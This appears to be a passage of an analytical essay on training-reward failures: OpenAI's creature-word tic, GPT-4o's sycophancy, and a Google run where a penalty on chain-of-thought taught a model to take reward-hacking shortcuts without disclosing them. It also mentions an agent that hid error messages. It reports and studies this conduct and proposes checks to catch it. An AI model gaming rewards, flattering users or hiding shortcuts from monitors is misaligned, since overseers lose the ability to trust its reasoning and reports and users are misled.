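OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creatures then appeared less often in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although the Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, goblins and gremlins appeared more often in its responses than in GPT-5.4's.

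As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the full instruction, which forbids the model from mentioning the six creatures above, or any other animal, unless it is clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction discourages the words without changing what the model has learned, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to remove it. Removing the reward and filtering the data should help later models more, but the post-mortem gives no figures for a model trained after both repairs, and a word filter catches only the tics that somebody has already noticed.

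### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google's case involved a penalty for reward hacking, not a reward model trained on people's preferences. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results without solving the problem.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the penalty accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Penalising a model for writing about shortcuts discourages the shortcuts only if what the model discloses matches what it does.

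A policy can avoid such a penalty by solving the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose a shortcut earns 0.3 points more than a proper solution, and mentioning it loses 0.5 points. A disclosed shortcut scores 0.2 points below a proper solution, and a silent one scores 0.3 points above it. Doubling the penalty lowers the score of the disclosed shortcut further, but the silent shortcut still scores highest. The agent that hid its error messages in the earlier example from Lang and colleagues had a similar incentive.

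The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google's researchers analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common,
- words about shortcuts became 61% less common, and
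- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop appears to measure the model's vocabulary, not the number of shortcuts it disclosed. If we treat the 26% as a rise in total shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, with undisclosed ones rising from about 11 to 46 and disclosed ones falling only from about 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to signs of shortcuts, not confirmed cases. Still, a developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving when it was probably taking more shortcuts.

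Google's researchers found the problem by measuring the solutions separately from the reasoning. They also looked at a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. Hiding the reasoning seems to have kept the model disclosing its shortcuts, but it doesn't discourage the model from taking them. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

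Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses three incidents at Anthropic. (CoT, or chain of thought, means written reasoning.) Redwood Research attributes the exposure in Claude Opus 4 to unclear priorities, because Anthropic had apparently not decided whether it wanted to avoid this kind of training.

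The damage from such a mistake may depend on how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still has more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this control didn't exist yet.

### Checks that could have caught these failures

If the developers' explanations are right, several of the tests described earlier could have revealed the problems. The table shows what each test would probably have found.

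| Test | Users' ratings | Nerdy reward | Penalty on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one feature and score again | Flattery raises the reward | "Goblin" raises the reward | Deleting the mention of a shortcut raises the reward |
| Best-of-n | More flattery | More creatures, but only with the Nerdy instructions | More silent shortcuts |
| Retrain without the suspected term | Less flattery | Fewer creatures in all settings | More shortcuts disclosed |
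| Measure the behaviour directly | A sycophancy test fails | Word counts rise | Solutions contain more shortcuts than the reasoning discloses |

Best-of-n sampling would not have shown the creatures spreading to other settings, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Someone who relied on it might have accepted a few extra mentions of goblins in a playful personality that accounts for 2.5% of responses.

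Sycophancy was an obvious feature to test in GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues had published their work on it in 2023, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Testing the old and new versions on a few hundred questions from users with mistaken beliefs or bad plans might well have been enough to stop the launch.

Hardly anyone would have put goblins on a list of features to test. A method that proposes features, such as ARGO, might have found them, but a rubric that describes a whole personality could easily leave out one kind of metaphor. A simpler method would be to count every word in the answers from the old and new versions and look at the largest increases. This takes a lot of text. If "goblin" appeared in 1 of every 10,000 answers before a 175% rise, a sample of 10,000 answers from each version would contain about one case before and three after, which could easily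 be chance. With 100,000 answers from each version, the difference would be much clearer, with about 10 cases before and 27 or 28 after. Searching through thousands of words would require even more answers to limit false alarms. Somebody would also have to decide which of the real changes matter.

A program could have caught Google's mistake by checking, before each training run, that the text passed to the penalty contained none of the model's reasoning. This check needs few resources and doesn't require studying the model's behaviour or predicting what it will learn. It would not have helped in the other two cases, where the developers applied the rewards to the text they intended.

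A test is much less useful if it relies on the same evidence as the reward. OpenAI's A/B test used the kind of ratings the model had trained on, and a search for suspicious words in Google's run would have examined the text that training had taught the model to change. A sycophancy test written by people who don't use the ratings, or an inspection of the finished code, can still reveal a problem when the reward is high.

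### How strong the causal evidence is

All three explanations come from the companies that trained the models. Outsiders can confirm some of the behaviour. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes GPT-4o's sycophancy after the April update, and users noticed the creature words themselves. But outsiders can't examine the rewards or the training data, so their accounts of the causes depend on what the developers published and are sometimes less cautious. For instance, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* states that the reward from users' ratings weakened the influence of the other reward models, but OpenAI had written only that it believed the changes as a whole had weakened its main reward.

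Google has the best evidence for a specific causal claim because it had a comparison run. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant when the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, so the penalty is the likely reason they became rarer in the other run. But the run was small, and the two runs were described only as "comparable", so they may have differed in other ways. The quoted comparison also covers only mentions, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts, which reinforcement learning might have produced anyway.

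Several observations fit OpenAI's explanation for the creature words. The words were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, the reward favoured them, and they became more common during training. However, they increased by a similar proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, which we would also expect if something else in training, such as another reward, made creatures more common everywhere. OpenAI is suitably cautious, writing that the evidence, taken together, suggests transfer from the Nerdy training.

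The drop in goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality is weak evidence that the reward caused them. Nerdy responses contained two thirds of all goblin mentions, so replacing them with ordinary responses would have cut the total by about two thirds even if the reward had played no part. Four training runs, covering every combination of with and without the Nerdy reward and with and without the reused outputs, would give a clearer answer. They would also show how much of the spread came from reinforcement learning and how much from fine-tuning on the model's own answers. None of the three accounts includes a measurement of how much each cause contributed, though frameworks like Apollo Research's are meant to make such measurements possible.

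The evidence about GPT-4o's reward is the weakest, because OpenAI changed several things together and reversed them together. A company might also prefer to blame a failure on a reward that it can easily remove. OpenAI's account of the decision to launch is more convincing, because a company has little reason to invent an admission that it overrode its own testers.

OpenAI could let outsiders test part of the goblin explanation without releasing a model. It could publish a few hundred answers written under the Nerdy instructions, each in two versions, with and without its creature word, along with the reward's score for each version. If the scores barely differed, the reward must have been responding to something else in those answers, and filtering out goblins would not have fixed the problem.
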